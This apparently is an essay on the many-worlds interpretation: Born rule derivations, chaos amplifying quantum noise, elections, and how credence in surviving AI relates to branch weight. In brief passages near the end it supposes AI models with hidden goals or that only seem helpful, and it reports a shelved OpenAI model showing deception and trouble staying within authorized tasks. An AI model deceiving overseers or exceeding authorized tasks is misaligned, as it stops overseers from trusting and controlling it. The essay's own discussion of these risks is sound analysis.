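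Greaves and Myrvold conclude that this leaves many-worlds "no worse off than any other theory vis-à-vis the philosophy of probability". Wallace accepts their position as a fallback but thinks his theorem achieves more. Jansson objects that one of the theorem's axioms, state supervenience, can't be justified without some prior notion of probability. If she is right, the fallback may be the best position available. It explains how people who treat weights like chances can learn from experiments, but critics can still ask why anyone should treat weights that way.

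### The dispute of 2026

In *Against Many Worlds* (July 2026), Adlam and Barandes argue that none of these approaches can succeed. They think a theory can obtain a rule like Born's in only three ways: assuming it as a law of physics, deducing it, or generalizing from experience.

They reject the first way because branches are not part of the basic physics of many-worlds. They compare this approach to deriving tables and chairs from a theory of chemistry and then adding a law that those tables and chairs must all be yellow.

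Adlam and Barandes use a dartboard to argue against deriving the Born rule from symmetry. A round board looks the same however anyone turns it, but a player who favors the upper left will still hit that part more often. Only the symmetry of the throwing matters, and many-worlds has no equivalent of a throw, because no process picks out one branch. This is a serious objection to Zurek, and to Sebens and Carroll. Wallace counts the absence of such a process as an advantage, since nothing has to break the symmetry. Adlam and Barandes think that without such a process, there is nothing for the symmetry to explain.

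They object to principles of rational choice on similar grounds. The usual reason to follow such a principle is that it makes success more likely, but a many-worlds theorist can't give that reason before establishing what "likely" means. Some of a person's successors will do the opposite of what good sense recommends and prosper anyway.

The remaining ground is experience, since physicists have always seen Born-rule statistics and so can perhaps expect to keep seeing them. Adlam and Barandes reply that every possible past is followed by every possible future, and that "only very rare branches" have the regularity this expectation requires.

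Baxter replied in October that the claim is true only if "rare" is judged by counting every sequence of results equally, whatever its weight. In the earlier example of 100 electrons, the sequences that roughly match the Born rule are a tiny share of all sequences but hold nearly all the weight, and the contrast grows with the number of electrons. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) had already noted that "almost all" physicists see violations of the Born rule only if each physicist counts equally, but it added that nothing in many-worlds singles out weight as the right measure instead.

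Baxter is right about the counting, and Adlam and Barandes can't easily disagree, because they say earlier in the same paper that the number of branches is not well defined. But their argument doesn't depend on the word "rare". If weight has no connection with probability, even a large weight gives nobody a reason to expect a sequence. Baxter accepts this and grants that they would be right about experience if they had ruled out the other two ways, so the disagreement depends on whether he may assume the Born rule.

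He does assume it. In his version, the probabilities concern which result each later observer finds in her own records, not whether a result occurs somewhere, which is certain. He compares this to dealing four aces to four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, yet each player has a 1/4 chance of it. He admits that the analogy is incomplete, because the players are already four different people before the deal, whereas the observer is one person before the measurement. He answers the point about yellow chairs by saying that his postulate doesn't give branches a new physical property. The quantum state already fixes their weights, and he postulates that those weights are probabilities.

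That is a fair answer about the chairs. Baxter's other main argument is that collapse theorists also have to postulate the Born rule, so many-worlds theorists don't need to explain it either. This comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the rule helps determine what happens in a collapse theory, whereas in many-worlds exactly the same things happen whether or not the rule is true. That makes it harder to say what would make the rule true in many-worlds.

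Adlam and Barandes's argument also faces a difficulty, because it applies well beyond quantum mechanics. They believe it probably undermines self-locating probabilities in general, including those in arguments about whether we live in a computer simulation. If so, Dr. Evil would have no compelling reason for any particular credence that he is a copy, even if he learned that there were a million copies. Anyone who thinks a million copies should make him nearly certain that he is one has a reason to doubt that probability always requires a process of selection.

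### What each route has to add

| Route | Extra principle | Who could reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Wallace | Axioms of rational choice, including agreement with one's future selves | Someone who wants fairness between branches |
| Sebens and Carroll | Events elsewhere don't affect credence in a local result | Someone who thinks extra copies of the observer matter |
| Zurek | Results have probabilities, which depend only on the state of the measured system | Someone who sees nothing for the probabilities to be about |
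| Lela | Records with the same possible divisions have equal weight, and enough divisions exist | Someone who counts branches |
| Greaves | A rational person cares about branches in proportion to their weight | Someone who cares about them differently |
| Greaves and Myrvold | Branch weights do the work of chances in betting and learning | Someone who asks why they should |
| Vaidman, Baxter | Branch weights are probabilities | Someone who thinks probability needs a single outcome |

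None of these arguments derives the Born rule from the Schrödinger equation alone. Several different arguments show that if anything about branches works like a probability, it should be the squared amplitude, so the case for the formula is fairly strong. There is much weaker support for the claim that anything about branches does work like a probability, and the most candid many-worlds theorists assume it.

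Laboratory statistics support the theory only given that assumption, or something close to it. A person who believes in branches because of those statistics has therefore already made the assumption, and she can't drop it and count branches equally when she asks in what share of them humanity survives.

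## Does quantum randomness change events as large as an election?

A detector turns the spin of one electron into the swing of a pointer. If a senator voted whichever way the pointer swung, a law could pass in some branches and fail in others. Since senators don't vote this way, quantum events can affect public life only if something else amplifies them. Chaos amplifies them in the weather and in many other systems.

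### How small differences grow

A system is chaotic if two copies of it that start out almost identical move apart at an exponential rate. While the difference between them is small, it follows

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt)

where d₀ is the difference at the start, t is the time since then and λ is the rate of growth.

Suppose the copies differ at first by 0.1 nanometers, about the width of an atom. A millimeter, which anyone can see, is ten million times larger. The natural logarithm of ten million is 16.1, so the difference reaches a millimeter after 16.1/λ, or about 23 doublings. If the difference doubles every second, it takes 23 seconds to reach a millimeter. Starting with a difference a thousand times smaller would add only ten seconds.

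In classical physics d₀ could be exactly zero, and the copies would stay identical forever. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow this, because no object has both an exact position and an exact momentum, and chaos stretches whatever spread there is. Zurek, in *Decoherence, chaos, quantum-classical correspondence, and the algorithmic arrow of time*, estimated how long the orientation of Saturn's moon Hyperion would take to spread out. Hyperion tumbles chaotically, with 1/λ equal to about 42 days. The time required is (1/λ) ln(I/ħ), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and I is the moon's action, roughly its energy multiplied by the time it takes to orbit. *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical* puts I/ħ at 10⁷⁷. The logarithm of that is about 177, and 42 × 177 days is about 20 years. By then Hyperion's quantum state includes every way the moon could be facing.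 Its surroundings continually decohere it, so on the many-worlds interpretation it faces different ways in different branches.

### Billiard balls and coin tosses

Most everyday things are much smaller than a moon and collide much more often. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) calculates how many collisions it takes before quantum uncertainty decides which object hits which. For billiard balls with a radius of 2.9 cm that travel a meter between collisions, the smallest possible uncertainty in where two balls meet is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ meters, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. Each collision multiplies this uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, where l is the distance between collisions and r is the radius, which gives a factor of 70. After eight collisions, the uncertainty is 70⁸ × 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ meters, or about 3 cm. That is about the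 radius of a ball, so nobody could predict, even in principle, which ball will be hit next. For bumper cars, it takes 25 collisions. In air and water, the uncertainty is large enough before a molecule's first collision.

Albrecht and Phillips then argued that a coin toss is a quantum event. The nerve signal that starts the toss varies by about a millisecond, because protein channels in the nerve cells open and close as water molecules jostle them. They assumed the hand moves upward at 5 meters a second and the flick adds another 5. With those speeds, timing errors in the toss and catch change the coin's time in the air by about 0.7 milliseconds. In that time their coin makes roughly half a turn, enough to swap heads and tails.

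Albrecht and Phillips assume a coin 1 cm across, though, which is smaller than a dime, and have it spin about 640 times a second. A coin tossed by hand makes something like 40 turns a second. At that rate the same timing error comes to 0.03 of a turn, which would change the result of perhaps one toss in twenty. The estimate leaves out the nerves' effect on how hard the thumb flicks, so an ordinary toss may still be largely quantum. Albrecht and Phillips rightly call their calculation a plausibility argument.

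Albrecht and Phillips also make a much broader claim, that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin. The philosopher David Papineau was sympathetic. He told a reporter that "all serious probabilities" are very likely "manifestations of quantum chanciness", and gave whether a child is female as one example. Nautilus' *Why Every Coin Flip May Be a Schrödinger's Cat* repeats his remark. But Albrecht and Phillips exclude a scientist's confidence in a theory, because they regard it as a state of mind. Their claim therefore doesn't cover someone's doubts about how hard alignment is.

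### How long before the weather is different?

A disturbance of a nanometer in the weather takes much less than 200 days to become a difference 1,000 km across. It would take 200 days, or 50 doublings, if errors of every size doubled every four days, but small errors grow faster than large ones.

The first steps may take only minutes. In *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues simulated turbulent air disturbed only by the random motion of its molecules. By their formula, eddies of size ℓ become unpredictable after a time of 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3), where ε is the rate at which the turbulence loses energy. With their figures for air near the ground, an eddy 10 cm across becomes unpredictable in about two seconds and one a kilometer across in about 17 minutes. They used a simplified model with a single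 number for each size of eddy, because no computer can simulate the full equations for air this turbulent. They don't know whether the result holds for real fluids.

Better simulations exist for larger weather systems. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran sets of ten forecasts whose starting conditions differed by only a tenth of the uncertainty in the best measurements. After 15 days the forecasts had no more in common than weather picked at random for that time of year. In reality, northern Europe was severely cold in early January 2016, but one forecast had Europe slightly warmer than normal and most of the United States extremely cold.

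| Size of weather feature | Time until small errors make it unpredictable |
|---|---|
| Under 10 km | A few hours |
| Under 200 km | Less than 3 days |
| Under 400 km | Less than 5 days |
| Under 1,000 km | Less than 10 days |
| All midlatitude weather systems | About 2 weeks |

The first row comes from *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) and the others from Zhang and colleagues. Their forecasts started with errors far larger than the jostling of molecules, but this makes surprisingly little difference. They found that the error E, as a fraction of its maximum, fits the equation

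dE/dt = (aE + b)(1 − E)

The term b represents errors that spread from small features, such as thunderstorms, to larger ones. When E is close to zero, it grows at the rate b, no matter how small it is. Cutting the starting error to a ten-billionth of the maximum would delay the loss of predictability by only hours or even minutes. In other simulations, the limit of predictability was 17 days in the midlatitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

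A recent result seems to contradict this. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took forecasts for 2020 from GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted their starting conditions until the forecasts matched what had happened. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts still had some skill after a month. When they put the same starting conditions into a different AI model, the improvement peaked at 21%.

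How fast branches diverge depends on how long two nearly identical atmospheres stay alike. Vonich and Hakim instead asked whether some starting point, chosen with hindsight, leads a model along the observed path. Such a starting point could exist even if its close neighbors lead elsewhere. GraphCast may also be the wrong kind of model for studying divergence. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the AI weather models they studied lack the rapid growth of tiny errors, because their training data leave out the small, fast motions where it begins. Of the four versions of Pangu-Weather they compared, the one that steps forward 24 hours at a time forecast well for 9.3 days and showed no such growth. The version with one-hour steps showed something much like it and forecast well for only two days. The limit of two or three weeks therefore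 still looks sound as an estimate of how long branches can share the same weather.

### The dispute over the 2028 election

In 2024 two members of LessWrong, Thomas Kwa and Oliver Habryka, disagreed about whether an observer could be more than 99.9% sure who would win the US presidential election four years later if she knew everything about the present except how future quantum events would turn out. Kwa thought she couldn't, because chaos would have altered too much by then. Habryka thought she could, because some large patterns survive in a system as big as the world, and she would see many more of them than human forecasters do.

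Kwa's calculation assumes that the best human forecast of the margin in electoral votes is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 76, and that a tenth of the variance is truly random. The predictable factors then have a standard deviation of 76 × √0.9, or 72 votes, and the random ones 76 × √0.1, or 24. If the predictable factors put one party ahead by 72 votes, the random ones have to shift the margin three standard deviations the other way to change the winner. Kwa put the chance of this well above 0.1%, but it is only about 0.13%. Kwa's case is stronger when averaged over all possible leads, since the predictable lead will often be smaller than 72 votes. The random factors would then change the winner about 10% of the time. The weak point is the assumption that a tenth of the variance is random, which is more or less what Habryka disputes.

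Another participant argued that there is at least a 10% chance of an election close enough for accidents to decide it, and at least a 1% chance that different quantum events would then change the result. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. But the 10% may partly reflect a forecaster's ignorance. If the present state of the country already guarantees a landslide, the loser might win in far less than 0.1% of the branches by weight, even though a forecaster who can't see the landslide coming is right to give a close race 10%. This objection is weaker four years ahead, because whether the race is close depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as who runs.

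The candidates' health gives a more direct argument. At Canadian death rates, a 75-year-old has roughly a 12% chance of dying within four years. If one in a hundred of those deaths depended on quantum events, such as a mutation that starts a cancer, that alone would give a 75-year-old about a 0.12% chance of dying in that time because of a quantum event. Candidates are healthier than most people their age, but they are also targets for violence, and four of the 45 men who have been US president were assassinated in office.

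A bullet grazed Donald Trump's ear at a rally in Pennsylvania in July 2024. The gunman fired from about 137 meters away, in a wind of 2 to 3 meters per second. One participant cited a rule of thumb that a crosswind of 1 meter per second moves a bullet about 10 cm over 400 meters. Drift grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a wind that strong blowing across the shot would have moved this bullet about 3 cm. If Bandak and colleagues are right about turbulence, branches that split half an hour before the shot had different gusts.

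### Would a storm have elected Gore?

The most detailed argument in the discussion concerned the 2000 election, which George W. Bush won because he carried Florida by 537 votes. In the state's Okaloosa County, Bush received 52,186 votes and Al Gore 16,989. One participant calculated that two inches of rain there would have lowered turnout by 1.8% and moved the county's result 634 votes toward Gore, enough to make him president.

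The 634 is 1.8% of Bush's lead of 35,197 in the county. But *The Republicans Should Pray for Rain* (Gomez, Hansford and Krause, 2007), a study of 14 presidential elections and the source of the turnout figure, gives it as a share of everyone old enough to vote. The county had about 171,000 residents. If three quarters were adults, 1.8% of the adults is about 2,300 people, or 3.2% of the 71,000 who voted. If Bush's and Gore's supporters were equally likely to stay home, Bush's lead would have shrunk by 3.2%, or about 1,100 votes.

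So far the correction strengthens the argument, but Gomez and colleagues also found that rain helps Republicans. The Wilson Quarterly's *George Bush and the Rain God* puts the effect at 2.5 percentage points of the vote for each inch of rain above normal. Lower turnout can't account for all of that. Horiuchi and Kang (2018), in *Why the Republican Party should pray for rain this November*, concluded that at least 1% of voting-age adults switch from the Democrat to the Republican when it rains on election day. In Okaloosa that would be nearly 1,300 people. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so Bush's lead would grow by about 2,600, and the storm would probably have helped him.

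Gore could still have won if Florida had been drier on election day. Some counties had unseasonable rain, and Gomez and colleagues think it may have contributed to the outcome. By their estimate, a tenth of an inch over a county with 100,000 voters would raise the Republican's share by 0.25 points and his lead by about 500 votes, which is nearly as large as Bush's margin in the state. The usual methods may understate the uncertainty in these estimates because neighboring counties tend to get rain together, according to Poliscidata's *Uses 73 Years of Historical Weather to Rethink Rainfall Randomization*. But Florida was so close that even a much smaller effect could have decided the result, and showers like these can differ between branches that split a few days earlier.

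### Who gets born

Chaos also affects who exists. Each sperm receives one chromosome from each of a man's 23 pairs, which allows 2²³, or about 8 million, combinations. Before that, the chromosomes in each pair swap segments, a process called recombination, at places that depend on the random motion of individual molecules. This makes the number of possible sperm vastly larger than 8 million.

Sperm take about two months to form, so for the first weeks after a branch point the same sperm exist in both branches. But hundreds of millions of them swim through fluid that constantly jostles them, and this jostling, along with slight changes in what the parents do that day, will probably lead a different sperm to fertilize the egg. (The egg may well be the same, since a woman's eggs go through recombination before she is born.) A child conceived more than a day or so after the branch point will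 almost certainly have different genes in most of the branches, and a different sex in about half of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman noted that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had only a one in eight chance of all being born male.

Kwa listed the changed genes of young children as one reason the 2028 election is uncertain. Those genes can't matter much, because nobody conceived after 2024 will be old enough to vote or run. Over longer periods, changes in who is conceived may matter more than changes in the weather. Two branches that divided in 1976 would today have almost nobody under 49 in common. Even so, the different people might get the same result from AI.

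### What absorbs small differences

Digital computers are built to suppress the kind of small disturbances that chaotic systems amplify. A circuit treats any voltage within a wide range as a 1 and passes on a clean 1 to the next circuit, so small errors shrink at every step. Designers who need more protection, for example against radiation, run three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote. If each copy fails independently once in a million operations, two of the three fail together only about three times in a trillion. A program with a bug at the branch point will therefore make the same mistake in practically every branch where it runs on the same input, unless it takes random numbers from a physical source.

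The protection isn't perfect. In 2003 a voting computer in Schaerbeek, Belgium, gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes. That is 2¹², the number a single flipped bit would add, and a cosmic ray may have caused the flip.

The effect of quantum randomness on brains is harder to judge. Someone who can reliably multiply 7 by 8 gets 56 in nearly every branch, so at least some thinking reaches the same result despite the noise that makes nerve signals vary by a millisecond. One participant in the election dispute compared political opinions to a circuit with backup copies, because many connections in the brain store them together. The same participant compared voters to builders, who still put a plank where the plans require if someone nudges it in the pile.

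When voters change their minds at random, the changes mostly cancel. Suppose one in a thousand of Florida's nearly six million voters had switched sides in 2000 because of noise in their brains, independently and with no bias either way. These 6,000 switches would typically have changed the margin by about 2 × √6,000, or 155 votes, well short of the actual margin of 537. The effects of rain or a candidate's death don't cancel in this way, because each affects many voters at once.

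Habryka is probably right that most of what determines an election, such as party loyalties and the state of the economy, changes little from one branch to another over four years. But the weather and the health of a few old candidates can differ between branches, and 0.1% is a very low threshold, so Kwa is very likely right that a typical election four years away exceeds it. One participant's guess of 1% to 10% seems reasonable, though a safe seat might fall below 0.1%.

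### A rough scale

The table compares two branches picked at random, with probability proportional to their weight, from all those that split at the same moment. The entries are estimates, based mainly on the weather research for the first month and little better than guesses for fifty years.

| Time since the branch point | Probably different | Probably the same |
|---|---|---|
| A day | Gusts and small showers, lottery draws with tumbling balls, the genes of children about to be conceived | Large storms, the result of any election that isn't extremely close |
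| A month | The day's weather almost everywhere, many road accidents, who catches which infection | The season's average temperature, most people's political opinions, software already in use |
| A year | The paths of hurricanes, the identity of nearly all newborns, the winners of a few very close elections | Most governments, the largest companies, the size of the population |
| Fifty years | Nearly everyone under 49, most political leaders, many companies and some wars | Geography, the laws of physics, perhaps slow trends such as falling birth rates |

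## Does a 20% credence in survival mean that 20% of branches survive?

It can, but usually it doesn't. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving AI might think that humanity survives in 20% of branches. She might instead think that it survives in either all branches or none, and not know which.

Let w be the total weight, relative to the present, of the branches in which humanity is alive in 2100. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) says that a later branch's weight, relative to the branch it grows out of, is its objective probability. The observer in Kwa and Habryka's dispute, who knows everything about the present except how quantum events will turn out, could in principle calculate w. Nobody else can, so people must spread their credence over its possible values.

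### One credence, three beliefs about branches

For someone who accepts the Born rule, her credence in survival, p, is the average of the values w might have, each multiplied by her credence in that value:

p = E[w]

(For theorists such as Greaves, who treat weights as degrees of care, p is the number she should act on, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Take three invented people who all put humanity's chances at 20%.

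Ana thinks the outcome depends entirely on accidents that haven't happened yet, such as an illness or a close vote. She is certain that w is 0.2.

Ben thinks everything that matters is already settled, though he can't tell which way. His credence is 0.2 that w is 1 and 0.8 that w is 0.

Carla has a credence of 0.2 that alignment is easy. If it is, she thinks w is 0.9, because a war or a blunder could still ruin things. If it is hard, she thinks w is 0.025. Her credence in survival is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2.

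Only Ana believes that humanity survives in 20% of branches. Ben and Carla are certain that the share is something else.

The three also disagree about cross-branch correlation, which is how strongly the outcome in one branch predicts the outcome in another. Pick two branches at random, with probability proportional to weight. For a known w, the chance that humanity survives in both is w². For an unknown w, it is the average of w². If the two outcomes were independent it would be p², and the difference between the average of w² and p² is the variance of w. The variance is largest when w can only be 0 or 1, and it then equals p(1 − p). Dividing by that maximum gives a number between 0 and 1:

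correlation = Var(w) / p(1 − p)

With p = 0.2, the maximum variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Ana's variance is 0, so her correlation is 0. Ben's is 0.2 × 1² − 0.2² = 0.16, so his correlation is 1. Carla's is 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.025² − 0.2² = 0.1225, so her correlation is 0.1225 / 0.16, or about 0.77.

Physics doesn't allow messages between branches, but suppose each of them got one from another randomly chosen branch, reporting what had happened to humanity there. The last two columns show what they should then expect in their own branch.

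| | Possible values of w | Credence in survival | Correlation | After news of survival elsewhere | After news of extinction elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 20% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Ben | 1 or 0 | 20% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Carla | 0.9 or 0.025 | 20% | 0.77 | 81% | 5% |

The correlation is also the share of a person's uncertainty that comes from not knowing w. Carla's total variance is 0.16, and her ignorance of w accounts for 0.1225 of it, or about 77%. That part is uncertainty about something already settled, like a digit of pi she doesn't know. The other 0.0375, or about 23%, comes from quantum events that are like future coin flips, and it would remain even if she knew exactly how hard alignment was.

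We can therefore infer very little about branches from a published estimate of the risk. It would help to ask the forecaster how far the estimate would move if they learned how hard alignment is. Ana's wouldn't move at all, while Carla's would go to 90% or 2.5%. Nate Soares, who has long worked on AI risk, is closer to Ben, since he thinks the outcome is probably overdetermined one way or the other.

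Someone with a 20% credence in survival can be at most 40% confident that at least half of the weight survives, because 0.4 × 0.5 is already 0.2. They must also be at least 20% confident that some branches survive, because the surviving weight can't be more than 1.

### Does a 99% risk guarantee survivors?

In the LessWrong discussion *what to read on the informal multi world model*, the reader who thought that a 99% chance of annihilation guarantees survivors in 1% of worlds also thought that only a chance of exactly 100% would leave no survivors. Someone objected that estimates like Yudkowsky's are degrees of belief, which can't be compared with shares of branches. The reader replied that anyone talking about Everett branches is talking about objective probability.

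That reply is right about branches, but it doesn't justify the guarantee. If 99% is an objective probability, then w is 0.01 and the claim is trivially true, but nobody in the discussion could measure w. If 99% is a credence, a version of Ben could hold it by assigning 0.01 to universal survival and 0.99 to universal death. The guarantee amounts only to the claim that a person who is 99% sure of doom must be at least 1% confident that some branches survive.

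Another participant took the opposite position, and thought it entirely possible, and was tempted to say probable, that AI research will kill everyone in "every single one of the (billions of) branches" that descend from the present. The critic compared humanity's fate to the result of a ten-minute computer calculation. If the program has a bug, it gives the same wrong answer in every branch, so the person waiting for the result is uncertain about something that was decided at the start. On this view, humanity might die in every future branch, survive in every one, or survive in some and die in others.

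A participant who knew the physics well objected to the word "every". Suppose a cosmic ray flips a given register in the computer with probability 10⁻¹², and error correction means that the calculation fails only if 200 registers flip independently, which has probability 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. All the world's computers together would be expected to produce one such failure every 10²³⁷⁰ years, but branches in which the calculation fails still exist. The Earth is much less protected against accidents than that computer, so the participant thought almost any halfway realistic route to survival would happen in at least one branch.

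Some of those branches would be very odd. In a discussion of *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, one commenter imagined a world in which the first few researchers to work out how to build a general AI all die of aneurysms, until people notice and set up a government to stop the research. The commenter didn't think this was the smallest quantum intervention that would work, but noted that less likely worlds tend to be weirder.

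The argument for at least one surviving branch is strong, but it depends on what counts as a branch. A component of weight 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰ is a separate history only if the interference it receives from much heavier components is even smaller, and nobody has done that calculation for a planet. If very light components count, the critic was almost certainly wrong to say "every". The critic eventually conceded that it was a poor example.

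But the critic's main point still holds if the outcome isn't the same in every branch. Something already under way could reliably kill everyone, or save everyone, in such a large share of branches that the exceptions aren't worth hoping for. The critic added that the two participants were much more likely to both be wrong about quantum physics than to end up in one of those exceptional branches. The critic gave humanity at least a 1% chance, mostly because people have limited ability to predict something as complicated as the world's response to AI.

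The objector agreed with more of this than the argument suggests, and thought that uncertainty about which model of the situation is right matters more than quantum uncertainty. The objector also thought surviving branches were overwhelmingly likely to exist, but that this didn't mean they held most of the probability the objector gave to things going well.

Ben's case shows how both can be true. Suppose the objector persuades him that even in the bad case there are survivors in freak branches with a total weight of 10⁻³⁰. His credence that somebody survives somewhere then rises from 0.2 to 1. But his credence that humanity survives in his own branch rises only from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 10⁻³⁰, a difference too small to affect any decision he makes.

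Another LessWrong reader overlooked this difference, assuming that if many-worlds is true, humanity always continues in some branch. The reader was more confident in many-worlds than Yudkowsky was in survival, and so saw many-worlds as a concrete hope for anyone who shared his pessimism. But a pessimist might be 90% sure of many-worlds and think that the surviving branches have a total weight of one in a billion. She should then be 90% confident that some branch has survivors, but still give humanity only a one in a billion chance of surviving in her own future.

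Several of these disputes come from treating statements about w as if they were interchangeable.

| Claim | What it says about w | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives in some branch | w is above 0 | Almost certainly true, if very light branches count |
| Everyone dies in every branch | w is exactly 0 | Almost certainly false, on the same condition |
| Everyone dies in nearly all the weight | w is close to 0 | Could be true; Ben gives it 80% |
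| Humanity survives in most branches | w is above 0.5 | Could be true, but nobody with a 20% credence in survival can give it as much as 40% |
| A 20% credence means survival in 20% of branches | w is 0.2 | Doesn't follow; only Ana believes that w is 0.2 |

### What if the branches are the possible worlds?

The philosopher Alastair Wilson's view of branches seems to threaten the distinction between credence and branch weight. Most philosophers who write about many-worlds treat the whole branching universe as one possible world, but Wilson proposes that each Everett branch is a separate possible world. He compares this with David Lewis's theory that every possible world is as real as ours, and that "actual" just refers to the speaker's world, as "here" refers to the speaker's place. Wilson argues that the physics doesn't force a choice between the two descriptions of the branches, so philosophers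 should choose the one that makes for the better theory overall.

In his version, worlds run in parallel rather than splitting, exactly alike up to some measurement and different afterwards. As *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) explains, an observer about to make a measurement already lives in one of many so far identical worlds, so she can be uncertain about which one is hers. Price and Greaves thought she had nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement.

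Wilson treats an ordinary claim, such as "humanity survives", as the set of Everett worlds where it is true, and its chance as the total weight of that set. If a person's credence is spread over possible worlds, and those worlds are branches, it can seem that a 20% credence in survival must mean that humanity survives in a fifth of the branches.

Wilson's 2020 book on this theory links credence to worlds explicitly. According to a review of the book, also titled *The Nature of Contingency*, its rule is that a rational person's credence in a claim should equal the proportion of worlds in which the claim is true, among those that match her own world up to the present. Carla can't apply the rule directly because she doesn't know that proportion, w. She has to average over her guesses about it, which gives 20%, as before.

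Carla also doesn't know some things about which of the already separated branches she is in. Suppose quantum accidents during the training of an AI model last year determined whether it has dangerous hidden goals. In Wilson's terms, worlds of both kinds fit everything Carla has seen, and she doesn't know which kind she lives in. Her credence here does range over Everett worlds. But every branch that starts from her actual present contains the same trained model, so her credence that the model is dangerous still isn't the fraction of those branches in which it is.

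Being able to imagine survival also doesn't show that some branch contains it. Wilson (2024), in *Four Grades of Modal Naturalism*, defends a view on which what people can conceive is not a reliable guide to what can really happen, and science has to reveal what is possible. Schoonen (2024), in *What Everett Couldn't Know*, turns this into an objection. He describes a man who has to judge whether he can cross a busy street before a car reaches him. The man pictures the crossing or remembers a similar one, without solving the Schrödinger equation, and Schoonen sees no reason why these methods should track quantum branching. If Wilson can't explain why they work, he can't explain how ordinary people know what is possible.

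Schoonen overstates this objection in the case of streets. Hugh has watched thousands of cars, and if the Born rule holds, things that happen often in similar conditions probably have a substantial weight. The objection is more serious for AI, because nobody has watched other civilizations build machines smarter than themselves. A person who judges that humanity "could" survive is relying on imagination and loose comparisons, which provide very little evidence about w.

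Some uncertainty does not correspond to any difference between Everett worlds. *Strong Determinism* (2022) quotes Wilson's statement that there can be "no contingency in an initial state that these worlds have in common", because for him contingency is variation between Everett worlds. The fundamental laws are also the same in all of them. The review of his book objects that a multiverse with completely different laws seems genuinely possible. Le Bihan's review, also titled *The Nature of Contingency*, points out that Wilson must deny that the multiverse could have failed to exist. Le Bihan prefers to say that the universal quantum state is neither necessary nor contingent.

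Whichever of them is right about possibility, people can be unsure about things that don't vary between Everett worlds. If the difficulty of alignment depends partly on a mathematical fact about what training can achieve, that fact is the same in every Everett world, and someone who doesn't know it has to give some credence to an alternative that is true in none of them. Many-worlds itself, if true, is also true in every branch, so the LessWrong readers' average credence of 51.6% in it can't be the share of branches where it holds.

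## How similar would AI outcomes be across branches?

A cause makes AI outcomes differ between branches only if it varies between branches and the outcome depends on it. The weather on the day a company releases an AI model varies between branches that split a month earlier, but it has almost no effect on whether humanity survives. The difficulty of alignment matters a great deal, but it is the same in every branch from now on. Ana thinks humanity survives in exactly a fifth of branches, so she has to believe in powerful causes that meet both conditions. Ben has to believe there are hardly any, because he thinks humanity survives in all branches or none.

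### What all branches share

Companies train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers in a network until its answers score well. What goals this tends to produce is largely a mathematical fact about the network, the data and the scoring. If systems that earn high scores for seeming helpful usually learn to seem helpful rather than to be helpful, this happens in every branch where people train them that way. People in different branches may try different remedies, but a remedy that fails for mathematical reasons fails for all of them. (Two training runs of the same kind can still turn out differently.)

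Branches that split today also start with the same chip factories, published research and trained models. Some other way of building AI might make alignment easier. But if companies would need ten years to make it competitive and dangerous AI is five years away, it will come too late in most branches.

Institutions make different people act alike. If the head of an AI company falls ill, the successor has the same investors, staff and competitors. Discoveries also depend less on individual scientists than the scientists' fame suggests. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, as Darwin and Wallace did with the theory of natural selection. Thousands of researchers now work on AI, so most advances would probably come at about the same time even if a few researchers had chosen other careers.

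### What can differ

Individuals matter more when only a few people make a decision. A presidential election four years away can have different winners in different branches, and one winner can refuse to sign a treaty that the other would have signed. Accidents matter too. The same fault in an AI system might do no harm and go unreported in one branch, but in another cause a disaster that frightens governments into acting while the most dangerous systems are still years away.

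Timing can decide the outcome even if the same people do the same work in every branch. Suppose researchers finish a reliable test for deceptive AI, on average, six months after the first AI capable of taking over the world, and each date varies independently between branches with a standard deviation of four months. The gap between the two dates then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 months, and the test comes first in about 14% of branches by weight. If the average gap were three years, the test would come first in about one branch in 10 billion by weight. The average gap is the same for all the branches, so someone who doesn't know whether it is six months or three years is uncertain about something they share.

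The figure of one in 10 billion is implausibly low because it relies on the far tail of a bell curve. If a war stops AI chip production for ten years in one branch out of a thousand, the test comes first in about the same fraction of branches. Rare, large disruptions can therefore matter much more than ordinary variation in people's schedules.

### OpenAI's decision in September 2026

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

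In branches that split a few weeks before the decision, OpenAI probably had the same trained model, the same tests and the same standards. A model's answers usually include some randomness, but it mostly averages out over thousands of test questions. If the model fell far short of the standards, OpenAI shelved it in nearly all of these branches. If it only just missed them and managers argued for days about the decision, one manager's illness could have changed the outcome. Outsiders don't know which case is closer to what happened.

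In branches that split a year earlier, OpenAI might have had a different safety chief or weaker standards, and training might have produced a better or worse model. In branches that split in 2010, OpenAI might not exist, since it started only in 2015.

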